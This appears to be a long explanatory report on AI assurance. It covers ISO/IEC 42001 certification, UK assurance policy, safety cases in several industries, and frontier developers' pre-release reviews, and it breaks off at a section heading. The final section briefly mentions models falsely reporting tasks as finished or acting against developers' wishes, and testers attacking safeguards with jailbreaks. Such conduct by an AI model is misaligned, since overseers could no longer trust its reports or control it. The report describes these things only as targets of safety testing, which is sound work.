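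Accreditation covers particular activities, so a certifier may be accredited for quality management but not for AI. The accreditation body publishes a schedule of what is covered. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI, issue 191, dated 17 April 2026, has 34 pages and lists BSI's offices around the world and what each one does. If the ranking tool's provider holds a certificate, the employer can look up the certifier's schedule in a few minutes. An unaccredited certifier may do good work, but the employer would have only the certifier's own assurance of that.

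### Earning an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The provider first defines the scope of its management system, which is the set of activities, products and sites it covers. It also writes a statement of applicability, in which it lists the controls it has adopted from the standard's annex and justifies leaving out any others. A control is a specific measure, such as a procedure for assessing how an AI system could affect people. Under the standard, the provider should assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, audit itself and have its senior managers review the results.

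The certifier then audits in two stages. In stage 1 it reads the provider's documents and judges whether the provider is ready for a full audit. It might find that the provider has written a procedure for internal audits but has never carried one out. In stage 2 the auditors check whether the provider does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch work in progress and examine records, such as the test results for a particular release of the ranking tool.

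Auditors cannot read everything, so they take samples. Suppose the provider has released 40 versions of its software and skipped the bias test on four of them. If an auditor picks five releases at random, the chance of missing all four is (36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36), or about 57%. A good auditor is more likely to find them by choosing releases that look hurried or that changed the model, but an audit that finds no lapses can still have missed a fair number.

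When auditors find that the provider has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity. It is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One missing test record might be minor, while the absence of any testing procedure would probably be major. The provider has to correct the fault and deal with its cause. If it skipped bias tests, for example, it could run them and then change its release software to block untested versions.

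The certifier decides whether to certify only after it has dealt with these findings. TÜV NORD's *Description of the certification procedure* (2026), a German certifier's account of its own practice, requires a review of whether the audit team's information is sufficient and whether the provider's corrections are acceptable. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier must verify that the provider has fixed any major nonconformity, but it can accept a plan for fixing a minor one.

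A certificate normally lasts three years. To renew it, the certifier carries out a recertification audit of the whole system before the three years end. IAS (2021), an American accreditation body, explains in training slides that the certifier must also carry out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, except in years with a recertification audit, and that the first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. Surveillance audits are shorter than the original audit, and each covers part of the system. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, or reduce its scope, at any time.

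Annual visits improve on the AI Act's internal control procedure, which includes no outside surveillance, but they are still infrequent for software. A provider that updates its ranking model every month will release about a dozen versions between visits, and the auditors may look at the records of two or three.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers of every kind of management system, from food safety to energy use. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems.

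Many of the requirements concern the auditors. Each must have at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. Each must also have completed 24 hours of relevant training and, within the past five years, at least ten audit days or three audits of management systems. The audit team as a whole must understand the client's line of business, the software development process, impact assessment, data quality and bias. It must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

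These thresholds are modest. One year of AI-related work could mean a year on chatbots, with no experience of systems that rank people. ISO compensates by requiring the certifier to define the knowledge each audit needs and assemble a team that has it, so the quality of the audit depends heavily on how seriously the certifier does this. For up to two years after the year of publication, a transitional rule also allows experience of three information security audits to replace the three AI management audits otherwise expected in a lead auditor's preparation.

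Other rules protect the certifier's independence. The certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits, whatever those audits are called. It may teach public courses and point out opportunities for improvement, as long as it does not recommend specific solutions. It also may not outsource the certification work. The client still pays the certifier, which raises the separate problem that payment could influence what the certifier reports.

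Before the audit, the client must tell the certifier whether it will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it cannot, the audit does not go ahead. A provider can therefore earn a valid certificate from auditors who never saw its training data, as long as the certifier had grounds to think the audit would be adequate without it. The employer can ask the provider what it withheld.

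### What the provider's certificate tells the employer

Suppose the provider shows the employer an accredited certificate whose scope is "development and provision of applicant-ranking software". The employer then knows that competent outsiders sampled the provider's work and found a functioning system for managing it. Someone at the provider is responsible for AI risks. The provider also has procedures for testing releases and handling complaints, and the auditors saw evidence that staff follow them.

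The certificate does not show that the tool ranks applicants accurately or fairly. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate and no limit on how far average scores may differ between men and women. The provider might test for such a difference, find one, record it, and have a manager accept it for stated reasons. The auditors could question those reasons, but could also conclude that the process had worked as designed.

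ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A badge reading "ISO 42001 certified" on an AI tool's login page would therefore misrepresent what the certifier attested.

The scope can also mislead a hurried reader. ISO/IEC 42001 is open to organisations that only use AI, so a software company could get a certificate for its own help-desk chatbot and display it beside the ranking tool. The employer should compare the scope with the name of the product it is buying, and ask for the statement of applicability. The certificate must identify the version of the statement it is based on, so the employer can check that it has received the right one.

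Even with these limits, an audit of procedures can cover things that a product test cannot. CEN-CENELEC's report gives the example of the EU's former medical device directives, under which notified bodies expected software makers to have their whole quality system assessed even when the law offered other routes. They reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively, so an assessor also has to examine how the manufacturer develops it and monitors it after sale. Similarly, a trial of the ranking tool shows the employer how the current version treats its applicants, while a sound management system gives some reason to expect that the provider will catch a fault in next spring's update.

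Reusable evidence can also reduce cost and duplication for buyers and suppliers, according to *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), a summary of a paper from the trade association techUK. If 200 employers are considering the same ranking tool, one thorough audit of the provider costs less than 200 questionnaires about its testing procedures, and the auditors will probably see more than any one employer could.

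### Certifying the product itself

A product certificate under ISO/IEC 17065 would come closer to answering the employer's question. The certifier would evaluate the ranking tool against stated requirements, have someone not involved in the evaluation review the results, and then decide whether to certify the tool. Depending on the scheme, it might use its own tests, a laboratory's results or both. CEN-CENELEC identify ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act.

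To certify ranking software, a scheme owner would have to settle matters that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to each company: which test applications to use, what counts as a correct ranking, how large a difference between groups is acceptable, and which updates require a new evaluation. Without a rule on updates, the certificate could cover a version that the provider no longer sells. These choices are hard, but agreeing on them would make the certificate informative.

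According to ISO, a product certification scheme may draw on an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work. A product certifier could rely on the earlier audit for the provider's procedures and spend its time on how the tool ranks people.

BSI already sells an Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service, which the UK government describes as independent verification that an AI system performs as intended, based on an assessment of its algorithms, models and datasets. BSI uses ISO/IEC document 24027 to standardise how it measures bias. The service is closer to testing than to product certification, and the government mentions a certificate based on that document only as a future possibility. The government left the certification of AI products out of its plans for the assurance market, which it said could complement such a regime "should a regime emerge".

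### Do certified firms perform better?

ISO/IEC 42001 is too recent to have a long record of results, but older management system standards have one. That record is hard to interpret because well-run firms may be more likely to seek certification. If certified suppliers receive fewer complaints than others, certification may have improved them, or they may already have been better, an explanation researchers call selection.

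David Levine and Michael Toffel addressed this problem in a 2010 study of ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. They matched Californian companies that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not, for a sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were far more likely to stay in business. Among the survivors, the adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster, but their total injury costs showed no clear improvement. Matching only makes the groups alike in characteristics that researchers can measure, so the adopters may still have had more ambitious managers, who would have expanded the business with or without a certificate.

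Growth after certification also does not show that quality improved, because a certificate can attract customers by itself. Ann Terlaak and Andrew King examined this in 2006 with 11 years of data on American manufacturing plants. Plants grew faster after certification, and operational improvements did not account for the growth. The gain was larger where buyers had more difficulty learning about suppliers, which suggests that buyers treated the certificate as a signal of quality they could not observe directly. An employer buying ranking software is in roughly the same position.

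The most encouraging evidence comes from workplace safety. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel combined certification records with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to study OHSAS 18001, a safety management standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. They reported in 2024 that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, and that certification then reduced their injury and illness cases by about 20%. Employers supply the injury records themselves, so some of the fall could reflect changes in reporting.

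If careful companies are the ones that obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, a certificate helps a buyer find a careful supplier, even if the audit did not change how that supplier works. But a legislator deciding whether to make certification compulsory needs evidence that it makes companies more careful, because a certificate that every company must hold no longer separates the careful ones from the rest.

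I expect certification to have a smaller effect in AI than it had on workplace safety, though nobody has yet had the data to measure it. Injuries are hard to overlook, and a factory can count them before and after certification. But a rejected applicant rarely learns that the software ranked them too low, so the ranking tool's provider gets much weaker feedback about whether its management system is working.

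### The UK's plan for better assurers

Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 covers one kind of audit. The wider market for AI assurance also includes bias audits, impact assessments, testing and advice, and most of it has no comparable control. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in this market in 2024, with about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion in gross value added, a measure of economic output. It acknowledged that the quality of these companies' services is unclear, and its September 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance considered three ways to improve that quality.

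One option was to certify or register people, so that a client could see that an auditor had the necessary skills. Another was to certify processes, such as a firm's method for testing the performance of AI models. The remaining option was to have UKAS accredit the assurance firms.

The government chose to begin with people because it judged the market too immature for certifying processes or accrediting firms. Standards for bias audits and performance tests exist, but many are new and few firms have adopted them, so certifying a process could suggest a consensus that experts have not reached. Process certification can also be slow and expensive. The government cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, which found that approval took six months to a year on average and that the cost deterred many firms. Accreditation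 would also be difficult, because UKAS needs a standard to assess firms against and assurance firms do very different kinds of work.

This is a reasonable order of work, although certifying people has its own weakness. An auditor who has passed an examination may still do a particular audit poorly, and even a well-qualified auditor needs a client willing to share its files. The government recognises part of this difficulty. It considers a regulated professional body premature, and it asked the group that will develop the profession to also map the information assurers need.

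That group, the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, from the professional body for computing that leads the consortium, gives it an initial term of one year. Its founding members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out what the consortium should produce in that year:

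- a skills and competencies framework for people who do AI assurance
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering those who follow it
- requirements on access to information for different kinds of assurance
- recommendations on data standards, international compatibility and the future of the profession

A certificate for individuals would come later, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) names AI auditing as the likely starting point. In September 2026 the code, the framework and the map of information needs were still in preparation, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). On 30 November Buckley described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway".

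Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 has gone ahead separately. UKAS was already running its pilot when the roadmap appeared, and it accredited its first certifiers of AI management systems before the consortium existed. In 2025 the roadmap noted that no UKAS-accredited organisation certified people's competence in AI assurance. PECB (2026), a certification company, has since announced that UKAS accredited it on 18 August 2026 to certify people who implement or audit ISO/IEC 42001 systems. An employer hiring someone to examine the provider's procedures can now ask for that certificate, but it would be little evidence that the same person can test a ranking model for bias. The consortium's framework has yet to define skills of that kind.

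## Safety cases: arguing that a system is safe enough

A certifier can confirm that a company follows ISO/IEC 42001 without assessing whether the company's product will injure someone. Regulators in several dangerous industries expect the operator to answer that question directly in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a British military definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must show that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment, so a case for a reactor on the Suffolk coast would not cover the same reactor on an earthquake fault.

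In conformity assessment, the assessor checks the object against requirements set in advance. Someone writing a safety case has to show that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular setting, so they must decide which harms count and how much risk is acceptable, and defend both decisions. For the ranking tool, a provider following Annex VI of the EU's AI Act compares its documents with Articles 8 to 15. Someone writing a safety case for the same tool would start with the applicants and work out how a bad ranking could harm them.

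*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) contrasts safety cases with compliance, where people assume that a technology is safe because it follows specific technical standards. This assumption is reasonable for ladders, because their standards draw on decades of experience with falls, but there is no comparable record for software that listens to emergency calls.

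The freedom to choose criteria is also a weakness, since an author can choose easy ones. A reader has to judge the criteria as well as the results, which takes longer than looking up a certificate. A safety case can also include a certificate as evidence, and a regulation can require a safety case.

### From reactors to oil platforms

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. They became much better known after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded and burned in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform's firewalls were built before it began processing gas, so they could hold back an oil fire but not an explosion.

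A government inspector had visited Piper Alpha the month before the disaster and missed the poor handover of maintenance work. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation. Regulations requiring this followed in 1992. The reasoning was that operators know their own platforms best, so they should have to work out what could kill the crew rather than wait for an inspector to find a breach. If Piper Alpha's operator had done this when the platform began handling gas, it would have had to ask which hazards the firewalls were meant to withstand.

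Railways, petrochemical plants and the armed forces also use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues list healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI among the later uses.

### Building a case for emergency calls

Sujan and colleagues planned a safety case for AI software in the Welsh Ambulance Service. The software listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of cardiac arrest. Operators miss about a quarter of arrests that happen outside hospital, and each minute's delay before defibrillation cuts the chance of survival by 10%. Two members of the group worked for the software's developer. Writing such a case would involve roughly eight steps.

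The safety case starts by drawing a boundary around the system and its use. Here the boundary has to include the operators as well as the software, because patients depend on both together. In a Danish study of past calls, the software recognised cardiac arrest better and faster than operators did. But in a later Danish trial with live calls, operators who received its alerts did not improve significantly. Sujan and colleagues suggest that false alerts may have made the operators trust the software less, or that the operators were already so good that they had little room to improve. The case should also specify the software version, the types of call and the languages.

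Next, the team looks for hazards. It can go through a call step by step and ask what would happen if the alert were late, false or missing. The obvious danger is a missed cardiac arrest, but a false alert might also send an ambulance away from a stroke patient, and an operator who has come to rely on the alerts might stop listening for gasping breaths. Engineers are unlikely to think of all this alone, so the team also needs working call operators.

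The team then decides what level of risk is acceptable. British safety law often requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing them until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The team could instead set a numerical limit or compare the new service with the old one. Sujan and colleagues say that developers and regulators usually negotiate what counts as acceptably safe, and that making the risks explicit is a more modest aim for a safety case.

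The team now breaks its main claim into smaller claims that it can support with evidence, and explains why the smaller claims together are enough. A small version for the emergency-call software might look like this, with invented figures:

- **Main claim:** at this call centre, using the software is acceptably safe for callers.
- **Argument:** the claims below cover every hazard the team identified, and each sets a limit that the ambulance service has agreed to and justified.
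  - **Claim:** operators with the software recognise more arrests than operators without it, and no later.
    - Evidence: a trial with simulated calls, then a supervised period with live ones.
    - Assumption: operators treat alerts on real calls as they did in the trial.
  - **Claim:** this is true for callers who speak Welsh as well as for those who speak English.
    - Evidence: separate results for each language.
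    - Doubt: the centre has few recordings of arrests reported in Welsh.
  - **Claim:** false alerts do not delay help for other emergencies beyond the agreed limit.
    - Evidence: dispatch times before and after the software's introduction.
  - **Claim:** software faults cut off or delay fewer than 1 call in 10,000.
    - Evidence: 30,000 consecutive calls without such a fault.
    - Assumption: those calls resemble the ones the centre will receive next year.

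The evidence in a safety case needs as much care as the claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to a claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to connect them. A safety case needs to explain why a test result supports a claim, so that readers who disagree can identify the step they dispute.

Recording assumptions and doubts helps the ambulance service know what to watch, although a team that wants approval can feel that it is weakening its own case. If there is little evidence on Welsh-language calls, the service could switch the software off for those calls, or have a second operator listen, until it has more recordings.

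Someone who did not write the case then looks for flaws in it. For instance, an experienced operator might point out that nobody tested calls from frightened children. The team has to find evidence, narrow the claim or change the system.

Finally, the service keeps the case up to date. Feakins and colleagues stress that safety engineers maintain a case from the start of development until the system is retired. They object to AI safety cases that begin when the product is finished. They note that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that testing is only one of many steps. Starting early also makes the case more useful, because the team can still change the design.

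### How much a clean test proves

The tree's claim about software faults rests on a statistical calculation. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If this chance is 5%, *p* equals 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

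After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 trials the bound is 1%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in 20 sets of *n* trials would be free of failures. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

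A product's true failure rate has to be much lower than the claimed rate for the product to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, a run of 30,000 trials produces three failures on average and has only a 5% chance of producing none. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of no failures is about 74%. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

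The Welsh service handles more than half a million calls a year, so it could collect 30,000 in about three weeks by running the software silently alongside its operators. Recording 30,000 cardiac arrests would be much harder, because the whole UK has only about 60,000 a year outside hospital. But no one needs to show that the software misses fewer than 1 arrest in 10,000 when operators miss one in four. When errors are this common, the team can estimate the software's rate from a few hundred or a few thousand cases and compare it with the operators' rate.

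The 3/*n* rule requires trials that are independent and representative of future use. Both conditions are hard to meet with systems that learn from data. Suppose a developer replays each of 300 recorded calls with 100 kinds of background noise, which nominally makes 30,000 trials. If the model fails on one caller's accent, it will probably fail in most of the 100 versions of that call, so the evidence may be worth little more than 300 trials, with a bound near 1%.

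Unrepresentative trials can be harder to notice. Suppose 1% of calls are in Welsh and the software mishandles one in ten of those. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000, ten times the claimed limit, but 30,000 trials in English without a failure would not have revealed it. Engineers can sometimes work out from ordinary program code which inputs it will treat alike, but they can rarely do this with a neural network, so they may not know which groups of callers to sample separately.

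The inputs also change after the test. Callers start using video, a new illness produces unfamiliar symptoms, and operators alter their questions because they expect the software to help. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI products depend on another company's language model, which that company may update without notice. After such an update, the team must reset *n* to zero unless it has a reason to believe that its old trials still count. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a cautious statistical framework for this problem in autonomous vehicles.

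### Claims and arguments in AI safety cases

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them on AI, to find out how people construct safety cases. They sort claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven families, which include tests, expert judgement, formal methods and data from live use. The categories can overlap. The reviewers aim to provide templates so that one company's "robustness claim" means the same as another's.

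Comparative arguments, which claim that an AI system is no worse than whatever people used before, deserve the closest look. Evaluators often use them because they have no agreed correct answer against which to score the system. Lee and colleagues point out that the older system or human procedure may never have been certified either. In the ambulance example, software "no worse than operators" could still miss a quarter of cardiac arrests. That may be an acceptable starting point, but the team should defend it openly. The weaknesses the review examines include comparisons with no explicit threshold for how much worse is too much, and test results with no stated quality criteria.

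Lee and colleagues also describe a move from justifying a system by its design towards justifying it by its behaviour, which does not fit well with the aircraft-engine comparison. Feakins and colleagues think developers who rely on tests of a finished model have missed the point of a safety case. Lee and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody writes a neural network's behaviour into a specification, so much of the evidence has to come from observing it.

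Both are right about different parts of the evidence. A developer cannot point to the line of code that makes a model recognise gasping, but it can explain why it chose its training calls, which accents it added after early failures, and why it leaves the final decision to an operator. Those choices give a stronger reason to expect good behaviour on untested calls than a record of clean tests alone does, for the reasons in the previous section.

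To keep a safety case current, some researchers link its claims to live measurements. If operators began dismissing most alerts, for example, the system would flag the claim that operators act on alerts, and someone would have to revise the case. Lee and colleagues tried their own approach on AI that evaluates bids for government contracts, a task closer to ranking job applicants than to flying an aircraft. The method can therefore be useful where the harm is an unfair decision, provided those writing the case list that harm as a hazard.

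### Putting numbers on confidence

A claim tree shows how the parts of an argument connect, but it does not show how strongly anyone should believe the conclusion. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, propose a way to calculate this. They give each claim, assumption and piece of evidence three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If *r* is the amount of evidence for a statement, *s* the amount against it and *W* a constant, usually 2, then:

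- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
- uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

With eight units of evidence in favour and none against, belief is 0.8 and uncertainty 0.2. With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. Stating uncertainty separately distinguishes a claim with strong evidence on both sides from one that nobody has examined, whereas a single probability could be 50% for both.

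The method then uses these numbers to calculate expected probabilities for the claims higher up the tree. If a claim needs several independent sub-claims to be true, their expected probabilities multiply. Four sub-claims at 95% each therefore give about 81% for the claim above them, so a case can be weak even when each of its branches is strong. When several pieces of evidence support the same claim, the rule depends on whether they are independent. Two test reports based on the same recordings should be averaged, because adding them up would count the recordings twice.

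Herd and colleagues also assign a probability to each step of reasoning. Suppose the team is 98% sure that its simulated-call trial was sound. It thinks operators are 80% likely to do equally well on real calls if the trial was sound, and 30% likely if it was not. The overall probability that they will do equally well is then 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3, or about 79%. Nearly all the doubt comes from the step from simulated to real calls, so the team would gain more from a supervised live period than from auditing the trial again.

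The analyst has to be clear about which statement the test results support. Entering 48 clean test calls as 48 units of evidence can give a belief of 0.96, but by the 3/*n* rule those calls only rule out failure rates above about 6%, which is far from enough to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

Many of the other inputs are expert judgements, and the arithmetic cannot make them more accurate. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed earlier methods for quantifying confidence and showed that they could produce implausible results. They found little evidence that any of the methods was trustworthy in practice, and advised against using them to approve critical systems without further validation. The new proposal is more explicit about its reasoning steps, but its example is illustrative. A real test would need a record of how often claims rated at 95% turned out to be true.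 For now, the numbers are more useful for finding the weakest branch of an argument than for deciding whether to switch a system on.

### Two cases for one product in the NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) divides the work between the company that makes a digital product and the organisation that uses it. Standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to hospitals, ambulance services and other care organisations. Both date from 2009.

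*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains how manufacturers and their customers divide the work of assessing clinical risk. The manufacturer identifies the risks in its design, reduces them and writes a clinical safety case that every customer can reuse. Each customer must then assess the risks of its own deployment, including updates and eventual removal. On both sides, a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, carries out the assessment.

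An English ambulance service that bought the emergency-call software could start from the manufacturer's evidence on speech recognition. It would still have to find out whether its operators can see the alert while typing an address, and what they do when the network fails. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, a health organisation can request the manufacturer's documents and should receive them. The employer buying a ranking tool has no such right to the technical file under the EU's AI Act.

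Much of this paperwork does not exist. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, and 204 replied. Where data were available, 17.3% of deployments had safety cases from both manufacturer and user, and 70.1% had neither. In the median organisation, about a quarter of products had both. No central body monitors compliance. The study counted documents, so it cannot show how many of the undocumented products are dangerous, or how many of the documented ones have a good case. But faults in such products do matter. A coding error in QRISK2, which calculates the risk of heart disease and stroke, led to a clinical review of seven years' worth of patients.

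NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018. This is a weaker obligation than Oskrochi and colleagues suggest when they call the standards legal requirements. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law. A duty to comply with information standards took effect in July 2025 and was extended to IT suppliers in February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions of the two standards to use these powers.

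Those revisions are still to come. Focus groups held for the review in 2025 all wanted clinical risk management to stay mandatory, and all found gaps, including in the governance of AI. They also wanted stronger checks on compliance. The NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the date the consultation closed. NHS England plans to publish its proposed approach in a response report. Until new versions appear, an ambulance service has to apply standards that do not adequately cover the risks of the software it is buying.

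### Automated driving

The 3/*n* rule helps explain why makers of driverless cars need more than test mileage. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. A large commercial fleet can cover the distance much sooner, but it carries passengers before the evidence is complete.

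UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, therefore calls for a safety case. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a non-prescriptive framework that emphasises evidence-based arguments, including about how the vehicle behaves when its main functions fail. The standard lists matters that the case must address but sets no pass mark for driving performance. For example, a developer could not leave out how its cars respond to a police officer directing traffic just because it had no good answer. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials*, a March 2026 survey, lists the 2023 edition.

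Governments have adopted the same idea. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles required manufacturers to supplement tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks, according to the text on EUR-Lex. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The global rules require vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulations and other test environments are credible, and monitor vehicles after sale.

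The UN's draft rules for automated driving rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to Japan's representative in session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, also notes that there is no single performance threshold. This approach suits driving, which varies endlessly, because a developer can build a system that passes a fixed set of manoeuvres but drives badly in other situations. It also makes approval harder, since authorities have to judge an argument that the system is safe. China told the forum that its own regulation would add more detailed provisions.

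The forum prepared two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. One is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July 2026 as draft Regulation No. 185. It will enter into force six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News had expected entry into force to take about a month.

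The other text is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement. Its members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. The American road safety agency's notice, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (NHTSA, 2026), explains that each country decides through its own procedures whether to put the text into national law, and confirms that the draft requires a valid safety case. A manufacturer selling in several markets could therefore use much the same argument in each application, but would still have to show that the evidence fits each country's roads.

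### Nimrod and the charge of confirmation bias

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them collect support for a conclusion they have already reached. This criticism gained force from the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a hot air pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft less than two years earlier.

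Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had been the best chance to discover the danger and that its authors had wasted it. They had left about 40% of the hazards open. Most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, had supported the case without examining it properly.

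Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, generalised the criticism in 2011, arguing that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She thought analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. She also found little evidence that safety cases prevent more accidents than other kinds of regulation do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has raised a similar worry about safety cases for AI. He criticises their "epistemic effects", meaning their effects on how people reason, and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence.

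One change defenders have made in response is to write counter-arguments, which safety engineers call defeaters, into the case itself. Under the claim that operators recognise more arrests with the software, a critic could add that the operators in the trial knew researchers were watching. The team must then answer the objection with evidence or accept it and weaken the claim. Herd and colleagues mention defeaters as one way to examine the steps between evidence and claim. Defeaters help only if someone writes damaging ones, and a team under pressure to launch can list only objections that it already knows how to answer.

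Another remedy is to have an independent reviewer challenge the safety case. Someone who did not build the system has less reason to defend it, and may ask questions that insiders no longer ask. But independence alone is not enough, since the Nimrod had an independent adviser too. The reviewer also needs time, access to the underlying evidence, the power to stop approval, and the willingness to use that power against a client.

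Feakins and colleagues accept much of the criticism and blame poor practice. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what everyone already believes. Feakins and colleagues say a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, so Greenblatt's alternative is close to what a safety case should have been. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for risk. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea.

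This defence is persuasive about what a good safety case would be. It is a weaker answer to Leveson's point about evidence, because a method that works only when people are careful and candid may do little for the organisations that need it most. A reader can at least look for signs that the authors searched for problems, such as a hazard that led to a design change, a claim that was narrowed after review, or a test that the system failed. If a long safety case for a new AI system contains none of these, its authors probably didn't search for problems.

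## How AI developers review their own models before release

The company that sells the ranking tool may not have built the model inside it. Many software companies rent a general-purpose model from a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and add their own instructions, data and interface. The developer will have reviewed the model before releasing it, and the company selling the tool may cite that review to the employer as a reason to trust the tool.

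Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, design these reviews mainly to find out whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. They test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it might act against its developer's wishes.

### From a threshold to a decision

A review starts from a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which the developer describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. Both developers define most of these thresholds in words. A model reaches CB-1, Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2, the higher threshold, if it could stand in for the rare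 experts whom anyone developing a new weapon would need.

Testers then try to determine whether the model has reached a threshold. They often use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because safeguards that block answers about pathogens, for example, also make it hard to measure the model's knowledge of them. Testers also look for unwanted behaviour, such as false reports that a task is finished.

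If the model has reached a threshold, the developer has to judge whether its safeguards are strong enough. These may include classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, and limits on who can use the model. Testers attack the safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around them.

The developer publishes its results in a system card, usually on the day of release. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the risks from its models more broadly. Senior staff decide whether to release the model. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders decide after an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

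The company checks its own product, as in the AI Act's internal control procedure, but here it also writes the requirements. Phrases such as "meaningfully help" give it a lot of discretion in applying those requirements.

### The review of Claude Fable 5.1

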